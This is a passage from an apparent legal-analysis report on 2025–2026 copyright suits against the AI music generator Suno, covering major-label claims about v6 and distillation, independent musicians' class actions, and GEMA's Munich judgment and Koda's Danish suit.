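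Constantin pointed out that Suno has not said which catalogues it used for v6, how much music they contained or how it trained the model. Without those details, outsiders cannot test Suno's claim that it excluded Universal's and Sony's music, or judge how much of v6's ability came from licensed recordings. The labels' experts examined the training data for the older models under a court-supervised agreement, but they have no comparable public record for v6.

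Under the Warner deal, Suno users need a paid account to download audio. In August 2026 Suno announced a monthly limit on subscribers' downloads from September, to make it harder to export music in bulk to streaming services. It also adopted watermarking and fingerprinting to identify its tracks elsewhere. A watermark is a signal, usually inaudible, that the generator adds to the audio for software to detect later. Fingerprinting software compares the sound of an unknown file with stored descriptions of Suno's tracks, without adding anything to the audio.

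Music Business Worldwide noted that these changes would help Suno comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. They could also help Suno answer the market-dilution argument, because a download limit reduces how many tracks one user can release and a watermark helps streaming services label or exclude them. But the Believe deal gives those tracks a new route to listeners. Suno will have to show that the limits outweigh the extra distribution, and it has not published figures that would settle this. None of the measures affects the claim that Suno unlawfully copied recordings to train its earlier models.

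### The claim that v6 learned from the older models

On 18 September, nine days after the launch, Universal and Sony filed a second suit, alleging that v6 still depended on their recordings. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reported the allegation and quoted from the complaint. The two companies had last amended their complaint in the 2024 case on 25 August, before v6 came out.

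The labels say that Suno used knowledge distillation, a method of training a new model to reproduce what an earlier one has learned. Engineers often use it to make a smaller, cheaper model. In this case the alleged process has four steps:

1. Suno copied the labels' recordings and trained its older models on them.
2. The older models generated tracks that reflected what they had learned.
3. Suno trained v6 on those tracks and on users' reactions to them.
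4. v6 acquired abilities that came from the labels' recordings, though none of those recordings was in its own training data.

The labels argue that this process only disguises the infringement. They call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree", which recalls the US rule against using evidence from an unlawful search. Copyright law has no such general rule, so the labels still need to connect v6 to an act that infringes their rights.

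Suno called the accusations fundamentally wrong in fact and law. It said it had trained v6 on licensed content, on interactions that included its community's contributions and preference signals, and on its team's accumulated knowledge (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*). Schwarzkopp read this as confirmation that Suno had used its old models' outputs as training data. Begeek translated the disputed word as users' "creations" rather than "contributions", which would fit his reading. But neither word establishes that Suno trained v6 on the audio of tracks made by its older models.

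Suno had earlier explained that its user data recorded which of two versions a listener preferred, not uploaded audio. That does not rule out the use of older models' tracks in developing v6, because a track generated by Suno is not an upload. Preferences are also of little use without information about how the two versions sounded, so learning from them probably involved some analysis of the older models' tracks. Suno could have used that analysis only to rank or adjust v6's outputs, which would be much less than training v6 to imitate the older models' outputs. Shulman gave the labels stronger evidence when he said on a *Billboard* podcast, as Schwarzkopp reported, that v6 built on its predecessors' outputs, experience and user data.

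Even if the labels prove distillation, section 114(b) may bar their claim, because they have not alleged that the older models' outputs contain actual sounds from their recordings. If the outputs were lawful sound-alikes, training v6 on them did not copy the labels' recordings. The owner of a composition could have a stronger claim if an output infringed its melody or lyrics and Suno copied that output to train v6.

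According to PayAuthors' list, none of the three counts in the complaint is specific to v6, and the labels can seek damages for the earlier copying without proving anything about v6. The allegation about v6 matters more to their demand that Suno stop using their recordings. An order covering only the retired models would have little effect on Suno, but one that covered v6 could stop the company from selling its main product.

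### Why other owners could still sue

A copyright licence is an owner's permission for a use that would otherwise infringe. Warner and BMG can give that permission only for rights they hold, not for Sony's music or another publisher's songs. The publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno on 17 August 2026, five days after the BMG announcement. It said its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion and it did not intend to settle. Denmark's Koda and Canada's SOCAN, which collect royalties for songwriters and publishers, had also brought claims by the time v6 came out. Two months later, the owners of rights in Presley's and Eminem's music also sued (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

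Permission for future use also does not excuse past use. If Suno infringed copyright by copying a song in 2023, deleting the resulting model in 2026 does not cancel the claim. The owner has to release the claim, usually in return for money. BMG announced such a release and Warner ended its lawsuit, but no similar announcement covers the owners who have not signed. Retiring the older models may help Suno argue that a court need not order it to stop using them, but it does not remove any liability for damages.

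A single song can also have several owners. Suno has identified BMG and Music Services as the publishers of "Johnny B. Goode", while Universal owns Chuck Berry's recording. If BMG's agreement covers the song, it settles BMG's claim over Suno's past use. Universal is still suing over the recording, and Music Services has not announced a deal.

Whether one co-owner can license a whole song depends on the country and the contract. In the United States, a co-owner can normally grant a non-exclusive licence to the whole work without asking the others, but must share the proceeds with them. A licence from BMG could therefore protect Suno's future use of a song that BMG only partly owns. But publishers often license only their own share, and co-owners can agree to require joint consent. In Britain, a licensee needs permission from every co-owner.

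The American rule helps Suno less with claims over past use. In *Davis v. Blige* (2007), a dispute over songs on a Mary J. Blige album, a federal appeals court in New York held that one co-owner could not use a retroactive licence to extinguish another's existing claim. The decision does not bind courts in Massachusetts or California, but its reasoning is persuasive. If one owner could settle everyone's claims, an infringer could settle with whichever owner would accept the least money, leaving the others with only a share of that payment.

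A label or publisher does not automatically control a performer's right of publicity, and Warner's opt-in for names, likenesses and voices reflects this. An artist who has not agreed can still object to a product that uses their voice, even if their label has licensed all their recordings.

### What else may have encouraged the suits

The licences may help the companies that are suing. Universal and Sony cite all three deals in their September complaint as evidence that a market for AI music licences exists, according to Schwarzkopp. Courts consider harm to such a market under the fourth fair-use factor. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court counted only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Under that test, an owner who can point to three recent deals with the defendant has a better claim than one whose licensing fee is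 only hypothetical.

Suno can reply that the deals are poor evidence of what training data are worth. Warner's agreement combined a settlement, a licence and the purchase of a business, and none of the partners has published a price. Brody told Axios that it would be wrong to think of the partnership as "a deal about the data", because its purpose was to develop new products. His remark supports Suno's legal position, although he was speaking about the business and may not have had the lawsuit in mind. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court also refused to count a request for permission against the defendant, because a company may seek a licence just to avoid litigation.

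The complaint documents the use of this argument but does not show that it motivated the labels to sue. They brought their first case 17 months before Suno signed any of these deals. The November plaintiffs sued after all three licences were public, so the argument may have motivated them, but this is only an inference from the timing.

The time limit for copyright claims is another possible reason, though the evidence is entirely circumstantial. Under 17 U.S.C. 507(b), an owner must sue within three years after a claim accrues. Suno launched its test version in July 2023, so it must have copied the training data for that version by then. If the period starts on the day of copying, a suit filed on 6 November 2026 can cover only copying done on or after 6 November 2023, and each month of delay excludes another month of copying.

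Most federal appeals courts apply a more generous rule: the limitation period starts when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have discovered it. Suno did not admit how it had trained its model until 1 August 2024, five weeks after the labels sued. A plaintiff who dates discovery from the labels' lawsuit would have until June 2027 to sue, or until August 2027 if it relies on Suno's admission. Suno could argue that its product gave owners enough warning before the labels sued, and it has already pleaded that Universal and Sony sued too late over some of the copying.

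In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages for infringement more than three years old. The justices assumed without deciding that the discovery rule was valid. A cautious lawyer would therefore have advised an owner in 2026 not to wait to sue, though none of the plaintiffs appears to have given the deadline as a reason.

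The third possible motive is Anthropic's settlement with authors in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Judge Alsup had already found that the training was fair use but the library of pirated books was not, so Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained the books rather than for training on them. No court set that rate for music, but applying it to the 60,202 recordings in Universal's and Sony's second suit would produce about $181 million. That is far below the suit's theoretical maximum of $9 billion but still a large payment for Suno.

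The labels asked to add their stream-ripping claim later that month. Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* said the timing "appears directly connected" to the Anthropic settlement. This is a reasonable inference, but the labels had also learned in May 2025 that Suno had downloaded audio from YouTube, and that discovery alone could have led to the claim.

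In another dispute, Sony and Warner argued that the $1.5 billion settlement was not enough and that Anthropic regarded it as a cost of doing business, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic still relies on Alsup's ruling to defend its training as fair use. Warner's position also shows that a music company can license one AI company and still oppose others.

### Why Universal and Sony have not signed

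Music Business Worldwide wrote that licensing talks between Suno and the two remaining major labels had "reportedly stalled" by the time the labels asked to add 61,026 recordings to the 2024 case. Its report did not name a source or explain the disagreement.

Complete Music Update suggested that Universal refused because Suno plans to keep its general music generator, which Universal sees as the main source of competing tracks. Universal settled with Suno's rival Udio after Udio agreed to replace its own general generator with a "walled garden", where users can remix songs by participating artists but cannot download or release the results. Suno plans to offer such remixes alongside its generator. A download limit reduces the problem, but subscribers can still download tracks and, through Believe, send them to streaming platforms.

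This explanation fits Universal's public choices, but it is Complete Music Update's inference and does not account for Sony, which was still suing Udio in 2026. Price may also be part of the disagreement. If Suno expects to win on fair use, it has little reason to pay a high price for a licence. The majors' claim could exceed Suno's value, so they have little reason to accept a low one. A ruling on fair use would change what each side can demand, so both have a reason to wait.

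### Who gets the settlement money

Some musicians object to the licences their own labels signed. The American Federation of Musicians, a union of instrumentalists, sued Warner and Universal, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (9 June 2026). The union alleges that the labels licensed its members' work for AI training without their consent and did not give them a share of the settlement money from AI companies.

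Universal had settled with Udio rather than Suno, so only the claim against Warner concerns a Suno deal. Suno is not a defendant in either case. A session guitarist who played on a record normally does not own its copyright, so he or she cannot sue an AI company for copying it. The guitarist's claim to payment depends on the contracts and union agreements that govern the recording, many of which were written before anyone trained AI models on music. The court may have to decide whether terms written for other uses also cover a licence for training, and whether money paid to end a lawsuit counts as income from the recording.

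The opt-ins that Warner announced may do little for session musicians. The opt-ins cover names, likenesses, voices and compositions, but a session musician may have contributed only a performance. Suno can train on that performance as readily as on the singer's, and the label can license both by licensing the recording.

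## Independent musicians' copyright suits

Musicians who write, record and release songs without a label often own both the compositions and the recordings. Independent musicians filed three copyright infringement suits against Suno in 2025 and 2026. Tony Justice, a country singer, brought a proposed class action in Massachusetts, and the songwriter David Woulard and others brought one in Illinois. The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, sued in New York through their company, Poseidon Wave Media.

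In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. The class is "proposed" until a judge certifies it.

### What Tony Justice claims

Justice, a full-time truck driver whose song "Last of the Cowboys" has more than 8 million streams, sued Suno in June 2025 and filed a companion suit against Udio in New York. His label, 5th Wheel Records, and his publishing company, My Heartland Publishing, are co-plaintiffs. The plaintiffs want to represent independent artists, songwriters and producers whose music has appeared on streaming services since January 2021, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*.

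The plaintiffs made four claims in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025). One concerns derivative works, meaning new works based on existing ones, such as remixes or translations.

| Claim | What Justice alleges | Result on 20 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, 17 U.S.C. 106(1) | Suno copied the songs to train its models | Continues; Suno did not challenge it |
| Derivative works, 17 U.S.C. 106(2) | Suno's outputs replicate or adapt the songs | Survived |
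| Circumvention, 17 U.S.C. 1201(a) | Suno bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher to download the songs | Survived |
| Tennessee Consumer Protection Act | Suno's outputs exploit artists' names and other identifiers, and Suno hid where the music came from | Dismissed |

### Why it helps to own both rights

Unlike the labels, Justice can make a claim over outputs because he also owns the compositions, and the section 114(b) exemption for sound-alikes does not cover copied melodies or lyrics. When Suno (2025) moved to dismiss the derivative-works claim, it said the claim rested on his recordings, where the exemption would help Suno. Three months later, in the Illinois case, Suno (2026) said the same claim rested on compositions, which is closer to what Justice wrote.

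A publisher could also sue over a copied melody, but it would have no claim if an output contained audio from someone else's recording. Justice alleges that Suno's outputs have included producer tags, like the one the labels cite. He can rely on the recording if an output contains a tag's original audio, or on the composition if the model re-created the tag and the tag is original enough for copyright to protect it. A producer's spoken name may not be original enough.

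Suno replied about "Johnny B. Goode" that the features in dispute belong to a publisher who is not suing. That defence does not work against a musician who owns both the composition and the recording. A film-maker normally needs a separate licence for each, so such a musician loses two fees rather than one if the film-maker uses an AI track instead.

Larger companies can also hold both rights. Round Hill Music's suit covers compositions and recordings, and so does a suit filed on 31 August 2026 by Gerencia 360 Music, an independent record and management company, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026).

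A musician who owns the copyrights to both a song and its recording may receive only one award of statutory damages. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), a federal appeals court in New York allowed separate awards for a song and its recording where different companies owned them.

### What the judge decided

Suno asked Judge Saylor to dismiss every claim except reproduction. It expects to defeat that claim on fair use, a defence that usually depends on evidence.

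A judge rules on a motion to dismiss before the two sides have exchanged evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether the claim is plausible. Saylor's order of 20 August 2026 therefore allows Justice to seek evidence. It does not establish that Suno infringed anything, and Suno can still win at summary judgment or trial.

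On derivative works, Suno objected that Justice had not identified a single output resembling any of the eleven works he was suing over, even though its service was open to the public and ten weeks had passed since it first raised the point. Suno cited California rulings in suits against Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI, in which judges had dismissed similar claims because the plaintiffs had not identified such outputs.

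Justice had instead listed about 100 outputs that resembled other people's songs. He also alleged that Suno had designed its model to mirror the music it trained on, and he cited remarks by the company's chief executive about the model's ability to replicate real artists.

Saylor found this sufficient. He wrote that there was "no categorical requirement" to produce the derivative work at this stage, and that it was plausible that Suno's model had imitated Justice's songs as well. He left proof of that claim as "a question for another day". He also rejected the argument about public access, because whether Justice can generate an infringing output now is a separate issue from whether the tool has ever generated one.

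McBrearty (2026), in *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It*, criticised the ruling because a music infringement case depends on comparing an earlier song with a later one, and Justice did not have to supply the later one. Saylor's inference is also weaker than 100 examples might suggest. Models most readily reproduce material that appears many times in their training data. A famous song may appear as the original, live versions and dozens of covers, while one of Justice's songs may appear only once.

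Judge Hellerstein was stricter in May 2026 with independent musicians' derivative-works claim against Udio. He dismissed it but let them amend it, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). The two judges may have disagreed about the law, or the musicians suing Udio may have pleaded fewer facts.

Justice will eventually need a Suno output to compare with his songs. If Suno has retired its older models as planned, he may have to search its records of what users generated. Poseidon Wave Media's *Complaint and Jury Demand for Damages for Copyright Infringement* (2026) estimated that users generated 7 million files a day. Nobody could listen to them all, so his experts would need software to find similar melodies.

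Saylor let the circumvention claim proceed on the same reasoning as in the labels' case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor denies Suno's motion to dismiss except to state law claim* (2026) reported that he held that YouTube's measures involved access controls, not simply copy controls. That summary is too strong if read as describing a final decision.

The Tennessee claim failed because of a mistake by Justice's lawyers. Suno had argued that federal copyright law overrode the claim and that Justice had not pleaded it in enough detail. His lawyers replied that they had cited the consumer-protection act by accident and had meant to claim unfair competition under Tennessee's judge-made law. But they did not ask to amend the complaint, and Saylor would not let them change the claim in a brief opposing dismissal. He held that they had waived any objection to Suno's arguments by not answering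 them, so he did not need to decide whether those arguments were right.

The case continues on the other three claims. Saylor does not appear to have certified a class by early December 2026.

### Registration and class certification

The owner of a US work must normally register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. Many musicians who release their own songs never register them. Justice therefore proposed a class of artists with registered works and a subclass of artists without them. The subclass does not claim infringement, and now that Saylor has dismissed the Tennessee claim, it has only the circumvention claim left.

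That claim could still be valuable, because courts have generally not required registration for it. At the minimum of $200 per act, the claim would be worth $200 million for a million unregistered recordings if Suno unlawfully bypassed an access control for each one.

Registering late also limits the damages an owner can recover. Under 17 U.S.C. 412, an owner generally cannot claim statutory damages for infringement that began before registration, unless they registered within three months of publication. For example, if a singer released a song in 2021, Suno copied it in 2023, and the singer registered it in 2025, the singer could sue but would probably recover only their actual losses and Suno's profits from the infringement. For one little-known song, that may not cover a lawyer's fees.

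A class action spreads those fees across many owners, but Justice must first persuade Saylor to certify the class. To certify a class seeking damages, Saylor must find that the questions its members share matter more than their individual ones, and that a class action is better than separate suits.

The questions of whether Suno took audio from YouTube and whether the rolling cipher controls access are largely the same for all the musicians, as is much of the fair-use defence. Ownership varies from song to song, because co-writers, producers or a former label may own a part. Some artists may also have licensed their music to Suno through Believe. The derivative-works claim is the hardest to handle as a class, because someone has to compare each song with a particular output.

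In 2013, a New York judge refused to certify a class of copyright owners suing YouTube, calling copyright claims "poor candidates for class-action treatment". In 2025, Judge Alsup certified a class in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but only for books from two pirate libraries that had usable catalogues. He left out another collection whose files were harder to identify.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books. The final settlement list contained 482,460 works, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The U.S. copyright lawsuits against AI companies continue unabated* (2025). Duplicates and missing registrations explain much of the gap. The number of works covered in independent musicians' suits will probably shrink by a similar proportion, or by more if musicians register their work less often than book publishers do.

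Justice says class members' songs carry International Standard Recording Codes, which identify individual recordings much as an ISBN identifies a book. His experts could match the recordings to Suno's training files by fingerprinting, as the labels' experts did. But a recording code does not establish who owns the composition, and a fingerprint database may not include every self-released track.

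In June 2026, the class-action firm Hagens Berman joined Justice's lawyers, which gives him more resources for the litigation. *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Suno offered independent artists cash grants the same week. The timing alone does not show that the events were connected.

Even if Saylor refuses to certify the class, the suit may have given its members more time to sue separately, though few could afford to. Under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974), a proposed class action pauses the limitation period for the individual claims it covers.

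### Woulard and the dispute over Illinois

Woulard, eight other musicians and a company called Attack the Sound sued Suno in Chicago in October 2025. They make similar claims about training and circumvention, with separate claims for their lyrics and for the rest of their compositions. They also rely on Illinois laws covering biometric data, publicity rights and deceptive trade practices. Jason Isbell and other musicians make similar biometric and publicity claims in their own suit, which they expanded on 24 November 2026, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026).

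Suno has not yet had to argue the merits. On 13 January 2026, it asked Judge Andrea Wood to dismiss the case, arguing that her court had no jurisdiction over a Massachusetts company that had not specifically targeted Illinois. If she declined, it asked her to dismiss or pause the case in favour of Justice's earlier suit, or transfer it to Massachusetts.

The plaintiffs point to Suno's paying subscribers in Illinois and say that its security contractor, Cloudflare, routes Illinois traffic through servers in the state. Suno replies that it offers everyone the same service and that Cloudflare chose where to put its servers. It cites a 2024 decision in which a Tennessee court found that Claude's availability to people in Tennessee was not enough to give the court jurisdiction over Anthropic.

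That decision helps Suno, but the law in Illinois is more mixed. Suno also cites *Illinois v. Hemi Group* (2010), in which the federal appeals court covering Illinois warned against allowing a company to be sued wherever people can open its website. But the court still allowed the state to sue Hemi, an out-of-state company that had sold cigarettes online to Illinois residents. Woulard can argue that selling subscriptions there is similar, while Suno can reply that Hemi knowingly shipped goods to Illinois addresses.

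Suno's request for a transfer may be stronger, because the witnesses and most of the copyright issues are already in Massachusetts. But Suno also argued that the Illinois claims were variations on Justice's Tennessee claim, which Saylor has dismissed, so the two cases now overlap less. Wood does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

### Poseidon and the missing licensing income

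John Emanuele and Richard Cupolo, the two members of The American Dollar, avoided the problems of a class action by suing on their own through Poseidon Wave Media. They filed their complaint on 12 May 2026 over 236 tracks covered by 164 copyright registrations, and said they owned both the compositions and the recordings. The complaint made a single claim of direct infringement, and the court assigned the case to Judge Castel, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Suno sued again, this time by Poseidon Wave Media* (2026).

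Emanuele had tested Suno in September 2024 by asking for songs that sounded like named tracks by the band. A request based on "Age of Wonder" produced tracks called "Echoes of Wonder", which Poseidon said had the same rhythmic structure and use of delay, an echo effect. The title is weak evidence that Suno trained on the song, since the prompt contained the word "wonder". Many of the musical similarities Poseidon listed, such as a sparse piano opening with reverb, are common in ambient music.

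Like the major labels, Poseidon used these outputs only as evidence of what Suno had copied. It did not claim that the outputs themselves infringed, even though it owned the compositions. This was probably sensible, because copyright gives little protection to a mood, a tempo or a piano sound.

Poseidon, a duo that had lived mainly on licensing and streaming since about 2009, counted Apple and Activision among its customers. It alleged that its licensing revenue had fallen by nearly 80 per cent since Suno launched, with a clear break at the launch date. Instrumental background music could plausibly be among the first kinds of music to lose business to AI generators, because an advertiser may need a mood more than a particular band.

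The Hollywood strikes could also explain a fall in the duo's income after Suno's launch, because the duo had licensed music to many television programmes. Suno released its test version in July 2023, during the writers' strike and in the same month that the actors' strike began. It did not claim to make "radio-quality" music until March 2024. A collapse in July 2023 would therefore fit the strikes better than competition from Suno, while a fall that deepened after March 2024 would be stronger evidence against the company.

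Poseidon would have needed several years of monthly accounts to separate these causes, because one national advertising campaign can distort a small company's annual income. It could also have compared its losses with those of similar composers in markets where customers adopted AI music earlier or later. Testimony from former customers who had switched to Suno would have been more direct evidence, since other customers may have left for a rival generator or a cheap music library.

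To recover its actual losses, Poseidon would also have had to show that the copying of its own tracks had caused them. If Suno could have attracted the same customers after training on other ambient music, copying these 236 tracks may have made little difference to Poseidon's losses. Poseidon would not have needed that proof to claim statutory damages, but evidence of lost licences could still have helped it answer a fair-use defence.

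Poseidon dropped the case before a court could examine any of this, filing a notice of voluntary dismissal on 3 August 2026, according to Copyright Alliance. Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno* reported that the dismissal was with prejudice, so Poseidon cannot bring the claim again. Plaintiffs often accept that condition as part of a settlement, but neither side appears to have announced one. Jamendo, a music-licensing platform, withdrew its own suit ten days later without prejudice, so it can sue Suno again.

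## European collecting societies' suits over compositions

A Munich court ruled on 31 July 2026 that Suno had infringed the copyright in six songs, while the American cases were still at the stage of motions and evidence. The plaintiff, GEMA, is Germany's collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It had already won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics in the same court. Koda, its Danish counterpart, is also suing Suno.

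### Why GEMA can sue in its own name

A collecting society licenses many owners' rights together and shares out the money, so a broadcaster or streaming service does not have to find every songwriter. GEMA has more than 100,000 members, according to its *Court rules in favour of music creators*. Members transfer their rights to GEMA, which can then sue over those rights itself.

ASCAP and BMI, the main American performing-rights organisations, are in a weaker position to sue. They license public performances, such as broadcasts and concerts, rather than the copying involved in training. Their members can also license performances directly, so the organisations' rights are not exclusive. Under 17 U.S.C. 501(b), only the owner of an exclusive right can sue for infringement, so the publisher or songwriter normally has to bring the suit.

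Besides its standard contracts, GEMA relied on extra agreements it signed between September 2024 and October 2025 with writers of the six songs, or with their heirs and representatives, according to the judgment in LG München I (2026). These gave GEMA exclusive rights over the songs' use in AI training and outputs. However, one of the three writers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", both by the band Alphaville, did not sign. In Germany any co-writer can ask a court to stop an infringement, but all must agree before anyone else can acquire the exclusive right to exploit the song. This probably explains why GEMA asked for an injunction on all six songs but damages on only four.

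### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA sued Suno on 21 January 2025. GEMA says Suno had ignored its repeated requests to take a licence. GEMA's staff and lawyers had tested versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model by entering each song's original lyrics, its title and a style. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, and they entered the same prompt several times.

| Song | Style in the prompt | Times entered |
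|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager, a German pop genre | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5", chorus only | Latino pop | 4 |

At two tracks per prompt, the 338 prompts would have produced 676 tracks. For each song, GEMA gave the court the track that showed the resemblance most clearly. It made no claim over the lyrics, which its testers had supplied.

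Suno did not deny that the six songs were in its training data or that it had taken them from YouTube. It argued that the songs were not original enough for copyright protection, that nobody could recognise them in the outputs, and that any resemblance came from GEMA's prompts.

### Proving that a track copies a song

Two melodies can sound alike because both use common musical material, so the court had to decide what was original in each song. Part of the verse of "Rasputin" clearly resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim", but the court protected the way the writers of "Rasputin" combined the verse with a new chorus. For "Mambo No. 5", GEMA relied only on the chorus that Lou Bega and a co-writer had added to Pérez Prado's instrumental. Suno's own expert found at least a little originality in five of the six songs.

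At a hearing on 9 March 2026, the judges played the originals and the AI tracks. They compared the two with the help of reports from both sides' experts, and refused to appoint an expert of their own.

Suno's best argument was that entering the full lyrics pushed the model towards the original, because syllables, stresses and punctuation largely determine the rhythm and contour of a tune. The court answered that words may determine where the stresses fall, but not the notes, chords or tempo. The same lyrics can become a slow ballad or a dance track. The court also held that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because nothing changes between one attempt and the next.

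The court was right about steering, but repetition still matters because GEMA could choose the closest match from as many as 352 versions of "Atemlos". Suppose a tune has 24 notes, and the lyrics and style leave the model three equally likely choices for each. The chance that one attempt matches every note is about one in 282 billion, and 352 attempts raise it only to about one in 800 million. Real melodies are more predictable, so a match would be more likely than this. Even so, choosing the closest of 352 versions cannot plausibly explain a long, close match, though it might explain a short one.

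The court also cited *Bob's Confetti* (2025), in which Roh and colleagues gave Suno nonsense verses that imitated the sound and rhyme of well-known lyrics. Suno still produced music very close to the originals. The experiment suggests that blocking only exact lyrics may not prevent copying. It does not fully refute Suno's argument about rhythm, because the nonsense verses kept the cadence of the real words.

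GEMA argued that Suno made the songs available to the public, which in German law means that people can access a work at a time of their own choosing. The court rejected this claim because some outputs had taken up to 176 identical prompts, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). GEMA won instead under the broader right of communication to the public.

### Whether a model contains the songs it learned

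GEMA also argued that Suno's model had memorised the songs, meaning that its parameters held enough of each song to reproduce it. If so, each copy of the model on a German server was also a copy of the songs. The same court had accepted this theory in November 2025 in *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the case concerned nine German lyrics. Very simple prompts had led ChatGPT to output the complete words of songs such as Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025). The court found memorisation by comparing the outputs with the lyrics in the training data. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. This evidence was more direct than GEMA's evidence against Suno, because the text at issue came from the model rather than the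 testers. Two texts are also easier to compare than two melodies.

Suno argued that its parameters held only general patterns and had too little capacity to store even 1 per cent of the training data. It added that nobody has a device that can play parameters. The court replied that total capacity was irrelevant, since GEMA had to prove only that the model contained six songs. Under EU law a copy can take any form. German courts ask whether a physical object holds the work in a way that lets people perceive it, with technical help if necessary. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards much of the audio data but still counts as a copy.

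The comparison is imperfect, because an MP3 file plays the same song every time, while Suno's model needed the lyrics and sometimes many attempts. The court explained that the model's network always computes the same probabilities from the same input, and that randomness enters only when the system chooses among them. This explains why the outputs vary, but leaves open how unlikely the model must be to reproduce a song before it no longer contains that song.

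Copyright experts disagree about memorisation, according to Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation*. Some argue that a model holds only scattered information and assembles a work when prompted. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided a week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court held that an image model that did not store its training images was not an infringing copy. The Munich court ruled differently largely because it found that OpenAI's models did store the works.

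Suno also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns unless the owner has reserved the rights. The court held that this can cover the preparation of training data, but not songs that remain in the finished model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The exception also requires lawful access, which the court said Suno had lost by circumventing YouTube's rolling cipher. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) contrasts this with a December 2025 ruling by Hamburg's appeal court, which read the exception more generously. But the Hamburg case was about compiling a dataset, so the rulings conflict less than they may appear to.

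In both GEMA cases, the court held the AI company responsible for the outputs rather than the person who wrote the prompt. Suno had chosen the training data, designed the model and caused it to memorise the songs, while GEMA's prompts had not specified the music. This reasoning would be weaker if a user uploaded a recording and asked for a close imitation, because the user would then have supplied the melody. The court also held that Suno infringed copyright merely by offering the service in Germany.

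OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). In March the EU's Court of Justice had heard *Like Company*, a Hungarian case about whether training a language model involves copying and whether the data-mining exception covers it. German courts must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law.

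### A German ruling on American training

Suno trained its models in the United States, where German copyright law does not apply. In October 2025 GEMA added a claim over the training and asked the Munich court to decide it under US law. The court accepted the claim because German law lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in the same court. The rule's drafters gave the example of an event organiser who infringes in one town after another. Reed Smith pointed out that publishers and labels cannot use this rule.

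The judges researched US law themselves and decided that all four fair-use factors counted against Suno, mainly because its model had generated tracks very similar to the originals. They treated *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* as different because the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown such outputs. On market harm, the judges cited YouTube tutorials on making covers of well-known songs with Suno, which show that people can replace a song this way but not how often they do.

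The judges also treated circumventing the rolling cipher as a violation of section 1201 and evidence of bad faith. Less than three weeks later, Judge Saylor left the same question open in the labels' case.

The Munich court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. For the four songs on which GEMA had sought damages, Suno must disclose its revenue and compensate GEMA for losses that have yet to be calculated. GEMA can enforce the injunction before any appeal is over if it provides security of €150,000 for each of the injunction's four parts. The damages may matter more than the injunction because Suno plans to retire its older models.

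The judgment was not final in August 2026. Suno said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal, according to Interspace Music's *German Court Rules Against Suno in GEMA AI Copyright Case*. Morrison Foerster expects an appeal to focus on whether GEMA's prompts were simple and open-ended.

### Koda's case in Denmark

Koda, which has more than 52,000 members, sued Suno in Copenhagen City Court on 4 November 2025. It wants the court to declare that Suno illegally trained on its members' songs and made them available to the public, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again, as Danish CMO Koda accuses company of stealing*. Koda also accuses Suno of stream-ripping from YouTube and of scraping lyrics without permission. The songs include Aqua's "Barbie Girl", MØ's "Final Song" and Junior Senior's "Move Your Feet" (Koda, 2025).

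Koda has published clips of Suno's tracks beside the originals and says they show how well Suno can reproduce both the lyrics and the music. The matching lyrics are strong evidence of copying only if Koda's testers did not enter them into Suno. If they did, the court will have to judge the music separately, as the Munich court did.

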